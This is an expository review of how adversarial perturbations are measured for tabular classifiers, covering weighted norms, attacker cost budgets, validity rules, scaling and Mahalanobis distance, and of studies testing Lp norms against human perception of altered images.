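A supporter of norms can reply that a small-norm test is a minimum standard. If a model changes its answer when every pixel moves by one brightness level, it will also fail against any attacker who can make that change and others. Failing the test therefore reveals a real weakness, even though passing it doesn't prove that the model is secure. The reply is a good one for image files because the pirate can adjust every pixel as well as crop the picture.

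This reply is weak in the lender's case. No applicant can carry out the smallest L2 attack, so a model could fail the L2 test and still be safe from every applicant. Training the model to pass would also probably make it somewhat less accurate on unaltered inputs, while protecting it against changes applicants can't make, such as changing their age.

### Weighting the norm by importance

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, keep the norm but give each feature its own weight. They imagine a loan applicant who lies on the form and doesn't want the bank's expert to notice. The expert will probably check income carefully and the number of pets hardly at all, so it is safer to lie about the pets. Their attack, LowProFool, measures a perturbation as √((v₁δ₁)² + … + (vₙδₙ)²), where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. It has four steps:

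1. Set each feature's importance to the absolute value of its correlation with the label, then rescale all the values by a common factor.
2. Start with no change, and take repeated gradient steps that reduce the model's loss on the wanted label plus a multiple of the weighted norm.
3. After each step, clip every feature to the range found in the data.
4. After a fixed number of steps, return the successful record with the smallest weighted norm.

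For a linear classifier, the smallest attack under this norm changes each feature in proportion to wᵢ/vᵢ². If the model gives two features equal weight but the expert rates one four times as important, the attack changes the less important feature sixteen times as much.

LowProFool succeeded almost 95% of the time on three of the four credit datasets and 86% of the time on the fourth. Its perturbations averaged 1.7 times the unweighted L2 norm of DeepFool's, but their weighted norm was smaller on every dataset, as expected, since LowProFool minimises the weighted norm and DeepFool doesn't. The experiments used correlations in place of an expert's judgement, so they don't show that a real loan officer would miss the changes. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) compares five attacks and rates LowProFool the most perceptible of the three without a fixed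 budget. It also finds that LowProFool tends to make relatively large changes to features whose values vary little.

A feature's importance to an expert is also weak evidence of how easily an attacker can change it. If age were only weakly correlated with repayment, LowProFool would alter it freely. Attack designers don't agree on how to use importance, either. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, describes the attack FIGA, which changes the most influential features instead of the least.

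### Cost and utility budgets

Kireev and colleagues replace the norm with a cost, usually measured in dollars. They ask whether a fraudster's switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible. That has no clear answer, but the switch does cost the fraudster something.

A cost function can treat increases and decreases differently, and the cost of a change doesn't have to be proportional to its size. Their example is credit "piggybacking", in which someone pays to share another person's good credit history. They assume that each purchase halves the gap between the buyer's credit score and the maximum of 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large.

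They describe two kinds of attacker. A cost-bounded attacker has the same budget for every input. A utility-bounded attacker considers the gain from each attack and goes ahead only if the gain minus the cost is at least some amount τ, which amounts to a separate budget of gain − τ for each input. In the loan example, raising income by $13,067 would be profitable for a $20,000 loan but not for a $10,000 one. (This follows Kireev and colleagues in counting the whole loan as gain, which makes sense only if the applicant doesn't intend to repay it.)

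The attack starts from the original record and considers every valid record that differs from it in one feature, using a grid of values for numerical features. It makes the change that raises the model's score for the target label most per dollar, then repeats the process until the label changes or the attacker can't afford another change. It needs no gradients, so it also works on decision trees. The median attack cost the minimum possible, but the average was 1.8 times the minimum, and a few attacks cost over 100 times the minimum.

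In one experiment on payment fraud data, the attacker could change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the payment card type for $20. With a budget of $10, the attack succeeded on 45% of the transactions that the models had classified correctly, averaged over three models. With $30, it succeeded on 57%. A $10 budget doesn't cover a change of card, so each successful attack at that budget cost at most $0.30. L0 would count changing the card and changing the device as equal, though changing the card costs 200 times as much.

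After listing the features an attacker can change, we can also try a simple defence, training the model without them. This lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3% on data about Twitter bots, but from 68.0% to 55.6% on home-loan data, which is not much better than guessing.

Adversarial training is an alternative when those features are too useful to give up. Kireev and colleagues approximate the cost budget with a weighted L1 limit and train on attacks within it. The defence worked against attackers who stayed within the assumed budget. It helped little against utility-bounded attackers on the home-loan data, where some defended models gave attackers a higher average profit than undefended ones. Training with a separate budget for each input worked better against utility-bounded attackers and about as well against cost-bounded ones.

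### Rules on valid records

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies and describe three kinds of rule that an altered record should obey:

- Some features can't change, such as a date of birth.
- Each feature has legal values, such as whole numbers from 0 to 120 for age.
- Some features depend on others, as when total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit-card debt.

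Rules about dependent features cause the most trouble for ordinary attacks. An attack that lowers mortgage debt but leaves total debt unchanged produces a record that a simple automatic check would reject.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that enforce such rules. One is CaFA, by Ben-Tov and colleagues, which mines the rules from the data. It runs a form of projected gradient descent adapted to tables, then projects the result onto records that obey the rules. CaFA produced more valid successful attacks than earlier methods, with fewer and smaller changes, but it becomes impractical when there are many rules.

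The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), by Simonetto and colleagues, uses rules that the tester supplies, and it works in two stages:

1. A gradient attack called CAPGD turns each rule into a penalty for breaking it. For the debt rule, the penalty could be the difference between the total and the sum of its parts. After each gradient step, CAPGD brings the record back within a distance budget and repairs any broken rules.
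2. A slower genetic search called MOEVA then looks for records that fool the model, stay close to the original and obey the rules.

TabularBench, a benchmark that supplies datasets together with their rules, discards altered records that break them, as Dyrmishi and colleagues explain.

Validity rules remove some of the attacker's options, so they cannot lower a model's true robust accuracy. But if a tester runs an attack designed for images and throws away the invalid results, the model may look robust only because the attack searched among impossible records. An attack that follows the rules throughout may find many more valid successes.

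Djilani and colleagues used CAA to test TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two foundation models for tabular data. Both were pre-trained on synthetic tables, and they classify a new record using labelled examples supplied with it, without further training. The next table compares them with XGBoost, which uses decision trees, and STG, a neural network for tabular data. Each cell gives the share of positive-class records that the model classified correctly, before and after the attack.

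| Model | Credit (9 rules) | Phishing (14 rules) | Intensive care (31 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

The rules still allowed effective attacks. The foundation models did much worse than STG but about as well as XGBoost, so this weakness isn't unique to them. Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of attack. On the phishing data, TabICL classified 82.9% of records correctly under CAPGD alone but 20.2% under the full attack.

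These experiments all apply the rules, so they don't show how many attacks the rules prevented. But they suggest that the distance budget often wasn't what limited the attacks. Doubling it from 0.5 to 1.0 made little difference to the foundation models on the credit and phishing data. On the phishing data, their robust accuracy fell by more than half when the genetic search ran for 200 iterations instead of 50, so a longer search might well lower the figures in the table further.

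Djilani and colleagues also tried a defence that replaces some of the labelled examples with attacked versions and leaves the model unchanged. It raised TabPFNv2's robust accuracy on the credit data from 9.0% to 41.2%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered records.

### Changing the record or changing the real object

A list of features may be valid and still be impossible for the attacker to produce. Kireev and colleagues cite a framework by Pierazzi and colleagues (2020) that places limits on attacks in the "problem space", the space of real objects such as programs or emails, instead of the model's feature space. A malware author edits a program, and software then calculates its features. One edit may change several features at once, and some combinations of features may not correspond to any working program. Lowd and Meek had also noted that the mapping from objects to features can be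 hard to work out, which may prevent an attacker from constructing the input they want.

Djilani and colleagues argue that their attacks can count as real-world attacks because numerical features represent the objects directly, though they accept that this may not be true of malware. The argument is reasonable for a credit application, which is mostly a list of numbers and categories. It is less convincing for phishing, where the attacker needs a working web address with all the required features.

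Attacker cost also depends on what the attacker does in the real world. The loan applicant might find a second job, forge a payslip or lie about their income, rather than edit the bank's database directly. Each option takes a different amount of money or effort and carries a different risk of getting caught.

### Objections to cost budgets

The most serious objection is that defenders rarely know the costs. Kireev and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, since the defender has to estimate the attacker's aims, costs and budget, and the value of each successful attack. They based some of their prices on darknet markets, but others are only illustrative, such as $1,000 for a fake university diploma. Their price of $1 for each extra dollar of income is surely too high for someone with a forged payslip. If the forgery costs a flat $100, so does the $13,067 increase in the loan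 example, and a lender who tested the model against a $1,000 budget at the original prices would have missed it.

Kireev and colleagues reply that a defender needs only a lower limit on each cost. If the true costs are higher than the estimates, the test already includes everything the attacker can afford. This is correct, but low estimates force the model to resist more changes, which can make it less accurate. On the fraud data, training against a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that leaving out the changeable features worked better.

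Costs also differ between attackers. A criminal group that forges payslips by the hundred pays less for each one than a single applicant would, and someone who can borrow a friend's car can claim to own one at no cost. The defender could use the lowest plausible price for every feature, but the resulting attacker may have more advantages than any real person has.

Measuring attacker cost also makes results hard to compare. Anyone can apply an L∞ budget of 8/255 to a new image classifier, but a $30 budget has little meaning without the price list, and prices change. TabularBench makes comparisons easier by fixing the data and the rules, but Djilani and colleagues still used a distance budget to limit their attacks on its datasets.

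Norms only partly avoid this problem because choosing a norm budget for tabular data also requires knowledge of the application, as Kireev and colleagues point out. Researchers who use costs can make their results easier to compare by publishing all their prices and the attack's success rate at several budgets, so that others can repeat the test with their own prices.

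## What a small change means for tabular and other feature data

The lender in the previous example measured income in units of $20,000 and age in units of ten years, and the L2 figures depended on both choices. Unlike images, tables mix dollars, years, categories and flags, and network-traffic logs and medical readings are just as mixed. To measure a change across such different features with a single number, someone has to decide, for example, how many dollars count the same as a year.

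### Units and scaling

In raw units, $10 of extra income and ten extra years of age both have an L2 norm of 10. The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the standard deviations are $20,000 and ten years, the two changes then have norms of 0.0005 and 1.

The scale also affects which attack is smallest. The lender's smallest L2 attack raised income by $2,400 and age by 2.4 years. If the lender had recorded income in units of $10,000, the income weight would be 1.5 instead of 3, and the model would make the same decision for each applicant. But the smallest attack would raise income by about $696 and age by 2.8 years. With income in single dollars, the decisions would again be the same, but the smallest attack would raise income by far less than a cent.

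Min–max scaling, another common choice, subtracts the lowest value in a column and divides by the range, so every value lies between 0 and 1. On a skewed column, its results can differ greatly from those of standardising. Suppose 999 applicants have incomes from $0 to $120,000, with a mean of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000. Their ages run from 18 to 98, with a standard deviation of ten years. Then one more person applies, with an income of $2 million.

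| Scaling | $20,000 of income, before | $20,000 of income, after | Ten years of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | 1 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Min–max | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.125 |

Under min–max scaling, an L∞ budget of 0.3 lets an attacker raise income by $36,000 before the millionaire applies and by $600,000 afterwards. Standardising is less sensitive to an extreme value, but the same applicant still more than triples the income change that a given budget allows. The lender could avoid most of this effect by using the logarithm of income, because a 10% rise is then the same size of change for everyone.

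Researchers can easily mistake the scale of a perturbation budget. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, standardise their numerical features, then describe an L∞ budget of 0.5 as 50% of each feature's range. On standardised features, 0.5 is half a standard deviation. For the 999 applicants, half a standard deviation of income is $10,000, while half the range is $60,000.

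Dividing each feature by a scale sᵢ turns L2 into √((δ₁/s₁)² + … + (δₙ/sₙ)²). This is the weighted norm that Ballet and colleagues use, with 1/sᵢ as the importance of feature i. Anyone who applies L2 to scaled data has therefore chosen weights, usually without asking whether they suit the attacker or the person who checks the records.

### Categories

Most models need categories encoded as numbers. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0s in the rest. Switching categories, for example from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0), changes two entries by 1 each, so the change always has an L0 of 2, an L1 of 2, an L2 of √2 (about 1.41) and an L∞ of 1. Going from a bachelor's degree to a master's is therefore the same size of change, under all four measures, as going from a bachelor's degree to no schooling.

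Numbering the categories works for education, which has a natural order, but numbering occupations could arbitrarily place a clerk nearer to a farmer than to a cashier. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* uses one-hot encoding for this reason, but suggests exploring alternatives such as Gower's distance. The basic form of that measure gives a categorical feature 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, divides each numerical difference by the feature's range, and averages the results. This removes the √2 that a change of category adds under L2 with one-hot encoding, but it still treats all categories as equally different.

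He and colleagues argue that the fixed size of a category switch distorts attacks, because any budget that permits one also permits large numerical changes. For example, with standardised income, an L2 budget of 1.5 allows one switch or a $30,000 rise, while a budget of 1 allows no switch but still allows a $20,000 rise. Under min–max scaling, a switch is larger than moving a numerical feature from its lowest value to its highest.

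Smaller budgets allow only fractions, such as 0.7 of one occupation and 0.3 of another, which no real record can contain. Software can convert these back into a category by picking the largest entry, but that halves the L2 change needed to switch categories. Moving just over 0.5 from one entry to another is enough, which is an L2 change of about 0.71, although the finished record differs from the original by 1.41.

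*Investigating Imperceptibility* tested attacks on the Adult dataset, US census records from which a model predicts income. When DeepFool attacked a neural network, it changed race in 10% of 6,513 records, sex in 5% and marital status in 17%. Two L∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3 never changed any of these, because a 1 could fall only to 0.7 and a 0 could rise only to 0.3, so no category could switch. The L∞ attacks had no rule against changing someone's race, and a budget above 0.5 might well have allowed it.

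### Features that move together

Suppose income and rent, both standardised, have a correlation of 0.9. Change C raises both by 0.5, while change D raises income by 0.5 and lowers rent by 0.5. The two are the same size in every norm discussed so far, with an L0 of 2, an L1 of 1, an L2 of 0.71 and an L∞ of 0.5. But people who earn more usually pay more rent, so D is a much stranger change than C.

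The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. It is √(δᵀV⁻¹δ), where V is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. For two standardised features with correlation r, it becomes

√((δ₁² + δ₂² − 2rδ₁δ₂) / (1 − r²))

For C, this is √(0.05/0.19), or about 0.51. For D, it is √(0.95/0.19), or about 2.24.

This is the same as rotating the axes until the features are uncorrelated, standardising along the new axes, and taking the L2 norm. Income and rent rise together along one new axis, where the standard deviation is 1.38, and move in opposite directions along the other, where it is 0.32. A move of 0.71 is about half a standard deviation along the first axis and more than two along the second. The result doesn't depend on the units of either feature.

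For a linear classifier, the size of the smallest attack in Mahalanobis distance is the input's score divided by the standard deviation of scores across the data. Suppose one model adds income and rent, another subtracts rent from income, and both give an applicant a score of 1. The smallest L2 attack has size 0.71 on both models. In Mahalanobis distance, the smallest attack has size 0.51 on the first model and 2.24 on the second, because applicants seldom differ much in the gap between income and rent.

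The Mahalanobis distance accounts only for linear relationships between features, and it can fail when one feature determines another. For example, the one-hot columns for a category always add up to 1, so the covariance matrix V can't be inverted without dropping a column or using an approximation.

A distance measure also doesn't guarantee that a record makes sense. *Investigating Imperceptibility* gives an example from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that records both exact age and age group. DeepFool turned an 80-year-old with no prior offences into an 18-year-old with 38, but left the age group at "Greater than 45". A validity rule can reliably exclude such contradictions, while a distance measure can only penalise them.

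### Thresholds

Some changes are small by all of these measures and still alter the correct answer. If a lender can't legally lend to anyone under 18, the right decision for a 17-year-old may change when they turn 18, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in age. A robustness test with a budget of 0.1 would fail a model that correctly changes its decision, and adversarial training with that budget would push the model towards making the same decision at both ages.

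Rescaling can't fully solve this. With a fixed scale, a norm depends only on the change δ and not on the original record, so changing an age from 17 to 18 is the same size as changing it from 40 to 41. Dyrmishi and colleagues similarly point out that changing an applicant's status from "employed" to "unemployed" alters one categorical feature but may be a good reason to reject the loan.

The opposite mistake is to count an attack as successful when the model's new answer may be right. In one example from *Investigating Imperceptibility*, a logistic regression model correctly predicted that a patient didn't have diabetes. DeepFool changed the prediction by raising the patient's glucose reading from 74 to 192 and their body mass index from 30 to 60. The paper calls that body mass index unrealistic, but the more serious problem is that a doctor seeing those readings might well suspect diabetes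 too. The paper's table of medical ranges classes a glucose reading of 192 as impaired tolerance, just below the diabetes threshold of 200.

### Measuring whether a change is noticeable

*Investigating Imperceptibility* proposes seven properties that an imperceptible attack on a table should have:

- Proximity: the change is small in L1, L2 or L∞.
- Sparsity: it alters few features.
- Deviation: it has a small Mahalanobis distance.
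- Sensitivity: it avoids large changes to features that vary little. The measure divides each numerical change by the feature's standard deviation and adds up the results.
- Immutability, feasibility and feature interdependency: the record obeys the three kinds of validity rule from the previous section, on fixed features, realistic values and dependent features.

The first four properties have numerical measures, all of which are norms or closely related to them. For example, sensitivity is L1 on standardised features, and the Mahalanobis distance is L2 on rotated and standardised ones. For the other three properties, the researchers checked the altered records against common knowledge and medical reference ranges.

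They tested five attacks on three models and five datasets. *TabAttackBench*, a later benchmark from an overlapping team, tests five attacks on four models and 11 datasets. Three of its attacks use L∞ (the fast gradient sign method and two iterative versions of it) and two use L2 (DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack). It combines the four numerical measures into one score, which ranks DeepFool as the best balance between success and imperceptibility.

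That score is hard to trust, and less informative than the four separate measures, because it is a harmonic mean, which the smallest values dominate. The benchmark uses a harmonic mean to make a poor result on one measure stand out, but low values are good on all four measures, so one good result can outweigh three bad ones. Suppose an attack changes every column (1), always produces outliers (1), and scores 0.2 for proximity and 0.03 for sensitivity. The ordinary average is 0.56, but the harmonic mean is about 0.10, which makes the attack look nearly imperceptible.

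### How many columns L2 attacks change

The formulas for linear models suggest that L2 attacks on tables will alter more columns than sparse attacks do. Both of these studies compare L2 with L∞, and their results conflict, but neither tests this prediction because neither includes an attack designed to minimise L0 or L1.

In *Investigating Imperceptibility*, the choice between L2 and L∞ made almost no difference to how many columns an attack changed. Successful types of attack changed an average of 7.4 to 8 columns on a diabetes dataset with eight numerical columns, and 29.8 or more on a breast cancer dataset with 30. On the three datasets that mix numbers and categories, they mostly changed the numbers and left the categories alone.

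*TabAttackBench* reports that L∞ attacks generally changed 80% to 100% of the columns in its numerical datasets. Of the L2 attacks, DeepFool typically changed 17% to 80%, and Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 0% to 74%. The paper concludes that L2 attacks "strategically modify subsets of features".

Some of these low counts come from attacks that changed nothing. Against logistic regression on the phoneme speech dataset, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed no columns and had an average L2 of zero. Logistic regression is linear, so the smallest L2 attack on it changes every column with a nonzero weight. Any low counts for that model probably come from records the attack left unchanged, or from changes too small to be counted. The two studies do agree on the breast cancer data, where every attack in *TabAttackBench* also changed more than 80% of the columns.

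The benchmark's counts for categories are also hard to interpret. Projected gradient descent changed about half of the one-hot columns on every mixed dataset, while the fast gradient sign method changed almost none on the neural networks. *TabAttackBench* credits the projection step with helping the attack handle categories. A simpler explanation is the random start, which moves each entry up or down before the attack begins. Clipping would then reset the zeros that had moved down, so about half the entries would end up different. At the stated budget of 0.3, none of these changes could switch a category.

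He and colleagues come closest to testing a sparse attack. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into 8 or 16 numbers and rebuilds the record from them. Their attack changes the compressed numbers, keeping the change small in L2, until the classifier mislabels the rebuilt record. They call this an on-manifold attack because the rebuilt records should resemble real data.

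Adding an L1 penalty on changes to the rebuilt record reduced the average L1 change on Adult from 4.45 to 2.55 and the success rate from 51% to 29%, but the average number of changed columns only fell from 4.66 to 4.55 out of 12. Four of the 12 columns are numerical, and the network will almost never rebuild a number exactly, so the count could hardly fall below four at any penalty. An L1 attack on the original columns can leave a number untouched, so this result isn't good evidence against L1 attacks in general.

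### Whether L2 attacks produce unusual records

An attack that changes fewer columns can produce a stranger record. Take the model that adds income and rent, and an applicant with a score of 1. The smallest L2 attack lowers both features by 0.5 and has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.51. An attack that changes only income has to lower it by 1, which gives a Mahalanobis distance of 2.29. **When features are strongly correlated, changing one of them alone can make a record less typical than changing several together.**

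The evidence from actual attacks again comes from comparing L2 with L∞. *TabAttackBench* counts an altered record as an outlier if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds a statistical threshold. The ranges below cover its four models.

| Dataset | L∞ attacks | DeepFool (L2) | Carlini and Wagner (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | about 100% | 20–46% | 14–34% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 22–51% | 6–9% |
| Electricity prices | 60–88% | 12–39% | 2–9% |

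The norm may not be the main reason for this large gap. The L2 attacks are minimum-norm attacks, while the L∞ attacks had a fixed budget of 0.3 and were not designed to use less. A fair test would use a minimum-norm attack for L∞ as well. Carlini and Wagner's attack also failed often, and an attack that barely changes a record won't produce many outliers.

Some of the reported distances don't fit the stated budget either. The phoneme dataset has five columns, so moving each by at most 0.3 gives an L2 distance of at most 0.67, but the benchmark reports 1.27 for projected gradient descent. The attack must have used a larger budget or a different scale on this dataset.

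The benchmark's formula for the outlier test measures the distance from the original record to the altered one, but its explanation describes distance from the centre of the data. As written, the test flags records that have moved far, whether or not the result is rare. It would flag an attack that moved an unusual applicant a long way towards the average.

*Investigating Imperceptibility* found a much less consistent advantage for L2. DeepFool's average Mahalanobis distance was larger than the fast gradient sign method's in 7 of 15 combinations of dataset and model. Carlini and Wagner's attack had a smaller average distance than the fast gradient sign method in 9 of the 10 combinations where it succeeded often enough to compare, but its averages include failed attempts, which tended to make smaller changes.

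DeepFool's results there suggest that the attack wasn't working properly, so we can learn little about L2 from them. Against logistic regression on the breast cancer data, its changes had an average L2 size of 1.70, compared with 1.53 for the fast gradient sign method. On a linear model, DeepFool should find the smallest L2 change in one step, so its changes shouldn't be larger than those of an attack that uses a different norm. It may have worked from the model's probabilities, which level off far from the boundary and would make its steps too long.

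He and colleagues compare their on-manifold attack with two L∞ attacks. With a budget of 0.5 on every dataset, the L∞ attacks produced outliers on 0% of the electricity records, 78% to 90% of the Adult records and 100% of the records in a phishing dataset. On the same three datasets, their own attack's rates were 2% to 5%, 9% to 17% and 8% to 18%. A single L∞ budget therefore doesn't keep records equally typical on every dataset.

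He and colleagues report 0% for electricity, while *TabAttackBench* reports 60% to 88%, partly because the two studies scale their features differently. The studies also test for outliers differently. He and colleagues measure the Mahalanobis distance between a compressed record and the centre of the compressed data, but their printed formula compares this distance with a threshold meant for its square. For eight compressed numbers, the threshold is then 15.5 instead of 3.9, so a record has to be about four times as far from the centre to count as an outlier.

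They also report an "in-distribution success rate", the success rate multiplied by the share of records that aren't outliers. For a neural network on Adult, their attack succeeds less often than the fast gradient sign method (51% against 96%) but has a higher in-distribution rate (43% against 21%). This product only estimates the share of attacks that succeed without producing an outlier. If half of all attacks succeed and half produce outliers, the product is 25%, but the true share could be anything from 0% to 50%. Counting those attacks directly would be easy and much more reliable.

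The comparison favours their attack because the outlier test uses the same compressed space in which the attack keeps its changes small. A change that is small in that space may also be large in the record itself. Even with no perturbation, the network rebuilt only 74% of the categorical values correctly on a dataset of 1,000 German credit records, so a record with 11 categorical features would have about three wrong values on average.

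### What scaling and masks can repair

Ballet and colleagues defend the use of Lp norms on tabular data. They argue that the usual flaws of these norms matter less there because nobody can manipulate a table the way they can manipulate an image. For example, rotating a photograph slightly can change most of its pixels without changing what it shows, but a loan application has no real equivalent of rotation.

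The defence of L2 is fairly strong on units and correlations. A defender can choose a sensible scale for each feature, or use the Mahalanobis distance, which keeps much of L2's convenience because it has a simple gradient and still works with randomized smoothing. If the random noise has the same correlations as the data, the certified region is a Mahalanobis ball instead of an ordinary L2 ball.

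A mask stops the attack from altering chosen features, so it can handle race, date of birth and anything else the attacker can't change. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe masking as the typical solution. They reviewed 61 attacks, 19 of which rely mainly on gradients, and 13 of those 19 are adapted from attacks on images. The adaptations usually add a projection step or a penalty for breaking a rule, and the researchers conclude that small changes to existing attacks may often be enough. One of these attacks also weights each feature by how hard it is to modify, so a norm can include some information about the attacker.

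Masking a feature assumes that an attacker can't change the value the model receives. A loan applicant can't change their age but can lie about it, so a lender should mask age only if it verifies applicants' ages.

Scaling and masks don't measure how similar two categories are, so someone has to supply those distances, perhaps as a table that puts a master's degree closer to a bachelor's than to no schooling. Rules between features also need a separate check. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a change is, which may have little to do with how difficult or expensive it is for an attacker to make. The threshold problem is the hardest to fix, because the right answer can depend on the record's exact original values.

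### A test that could settle the question

To compare the norms fairly, researchers would need strong minimum-norm attacks for L0, L1, L2, L∞ and the Mahalanobis distance. They would run all five on the same models, with the same scaling, masks and validity rules, and compare only records on which every attack succeeded. Using the original features, they would count the changed columns and measure how far each altered record lies from the centre of the data. This would show whether L2 attacks change more columns than sparse attacks do, and whether they produce more or fewer unusual records.

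The three attack studies in this section rely on formulas and the researchers' own judgement, so they don't show whether any of these distances matches what people mean by a small change. The obvious next step is to show altered records to loan officers or doctors and ask them separately whether each record looks altered and what the correct decision is now.

The most useful records would come in pairs whose changes have the same scaled L2 norm. One pair could raise income and rent together in one record and move them in opposite directions in the other. Another could take one applicant from 17 to 18 and another from 40 to 41. If experts treated the two changes in each pair alike, scaled L2 would be a reasonable measure for that table. If they distinguished only the changes in the first pair, the Mahalanobis distance would probably be enough. If their decisions changed at 18 but not at 41,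 no fixed norm could give the two age changes different sizes, and the test would also need a rule about age.

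## Whether a small norm leaves an input's meaning unchanged

Researchers have tested norms against human judgement for images, since almost anyone can say whether a picture shows a dog or a truck. Their results bear on two claims. The first is that images that look alike are always close in the norm. The second is that images close in the norm always look alike, so a small enough perturbation can't change what a picture shows. Adversarial training and certificates depend mainly on the second, because they require a model to give the same answer everywhere within the perturbation budget.

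### Similar images that are far apart

Similar images can be far apart. Suppose a 32-by-32 colour picture consists of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Hardly anyone would notice if the pattern shifted by one pixel, but the shift swaps black and white at every pixel. All 3,072 values change by 1, so the L2 norm of the change is √3,072, or about 55.4, the largest possible.

Slight shifts and rotations of photographs can also produce large norms. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives the distances for pictures of a dog and a horse from CIFAR-10 after such changes. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, the L2 norm was at least 15.8, and the L∞ norm was at least 0.87. That L2 norm is more than 30 times the usual limit of 0.5. The pictures still plainly show a dog and a horse, but a neural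 network labelled them a cat and a truck.

A norm budget excludes many attacks that viewers would accept, such as the cropping that video pirates use. This limits what we can conclude from a good robustness score, but we can't tell from it whether the changes within the budget are harmless.

### Asking people to label altered images

To find out, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 small images, choosing from ten labels. Some participants saw unaltered images, some saw images altered to fool a neural network, and the rest saw images altered to fool people as well. Each participant saw only one kind, so nobody could compare an altered image with its original.

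For the L0 test, a member of the team manually edited handwritten digits, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. For L2 and L∞, the researchers ran gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs and guided them with SSIM, a formula that compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images. They aimed for high similarity to fool only the network and low similarity to fool people too. The table shows how often participants gave the original label.

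| Norm and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 (photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The two kinds of altered image in each row are about equally far from the originals, but people read them very differently. The L0 result is the clearest, because participants were almost as confident about the edited digits as about the originals. For the photographs altered to fool people, participants' average confidence fell from over 4 to about 3 on a five-point scale. Many of those photographs had probably become hard to read without clearly showing something else.

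The budgets for photographs were also large. An L2 norm of 6 is twelve times the usual CIFAR-10 budget and, if spread evenly, changes each value by about 28 brightness levels. An L∞ norm of 0.1 allows each value to change by about 25 levels, compared with the usual eight. Sharif and colleagues chose the L2 limit themselves because they found no accepted one, and they acknowledge that smaller limits might be safe. Their study shows that two images within these budgets of each other can look different, but it does not show this for the standard budgets.

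### When people first notice a change

People usually notice a perturbation well before it changes what they think a picture shows. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured when people first notice one. They enrolled 68 people and kept the 42 who passed attention checks. Each participant started with a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step, and stopped when the picture first looked different.

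Some of the perturbations had the same size in every Lp norm. For example, two of them changed 288 red values in the cat picture by the same amount per step, but one scattered the changes at random and the other placed them around the eyes. Participants typically noticed the scattered changes when they reached 62 brightness levels and the changes around the eyes when they reached 37. If noticing depended only on an Lp norm, the two figures would have been the same.

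In the panda picture, participants noticed a change to a central square of 101 by 101 pixels at about 6 levels, but they noticed a change to the whole picture only at about 9.5. Yet at any given level, the change to the whole picture is at least as large in every Lp norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the edge of the square.

They reject all Lp norms as models of what people notice, but L3 came closest. L3 is the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute changes. Its value relative to the size of the original image varied least at the point where people noticed a change. L3 also did better than SSIM and a distance calculated inside a neural network. It falls between L2 and L∞. An attacker who halves each change can alter eight times as many features with the same L3 norm, compared with four times as many under L2. This is weak evidence for using L3 in practice because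 it comes from only three photographs, and eight of the ten perturbations were artificial patterns.

L2 matches human judgment better on ordinary attacks. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, applied six attacks to 12 photographs at five strengths each. Eighteen people compared the 360 resulting images side by side with the originals and rated each change on a scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.958 for L2, 0.915 for L0 and 0.645 for L∞, where 1 would mean that the measure orders the images exactly as people do.

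Fezza and colleagues tested 15 established measures of image quality, and only one had a higher rank correlation (0.973) than L2. Another, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, tied with L2 because, for images of one size, it is calculated from the L2 norm and ranks them in the same order. The study's results for L2 therefore don't support its conclusion that Lp norms are unsuitable and that established quality measures would be better.

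The two studies are compatible. Fezza and colleagues used gradient attacks that ranged from invisible to severe, so most sensible measures would rank them fairly well. Sen and colleagues designed patterns whose visibility does not match their size. L2 seems to be a fair guide to the visibility of ordinary attacks, but a poor one when the attacker chooses where to put the change.

More recent tests have also measured whether people notice the changes. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a way to alter photographs of people so that image generators can't learn their faces. Twenty-six volunteers compared altered faces with the originals, and did no better than chance at an L∞ budget of 4/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people saw 40 images from four attacks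 with the same L∞ budget of 16 levels, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others.

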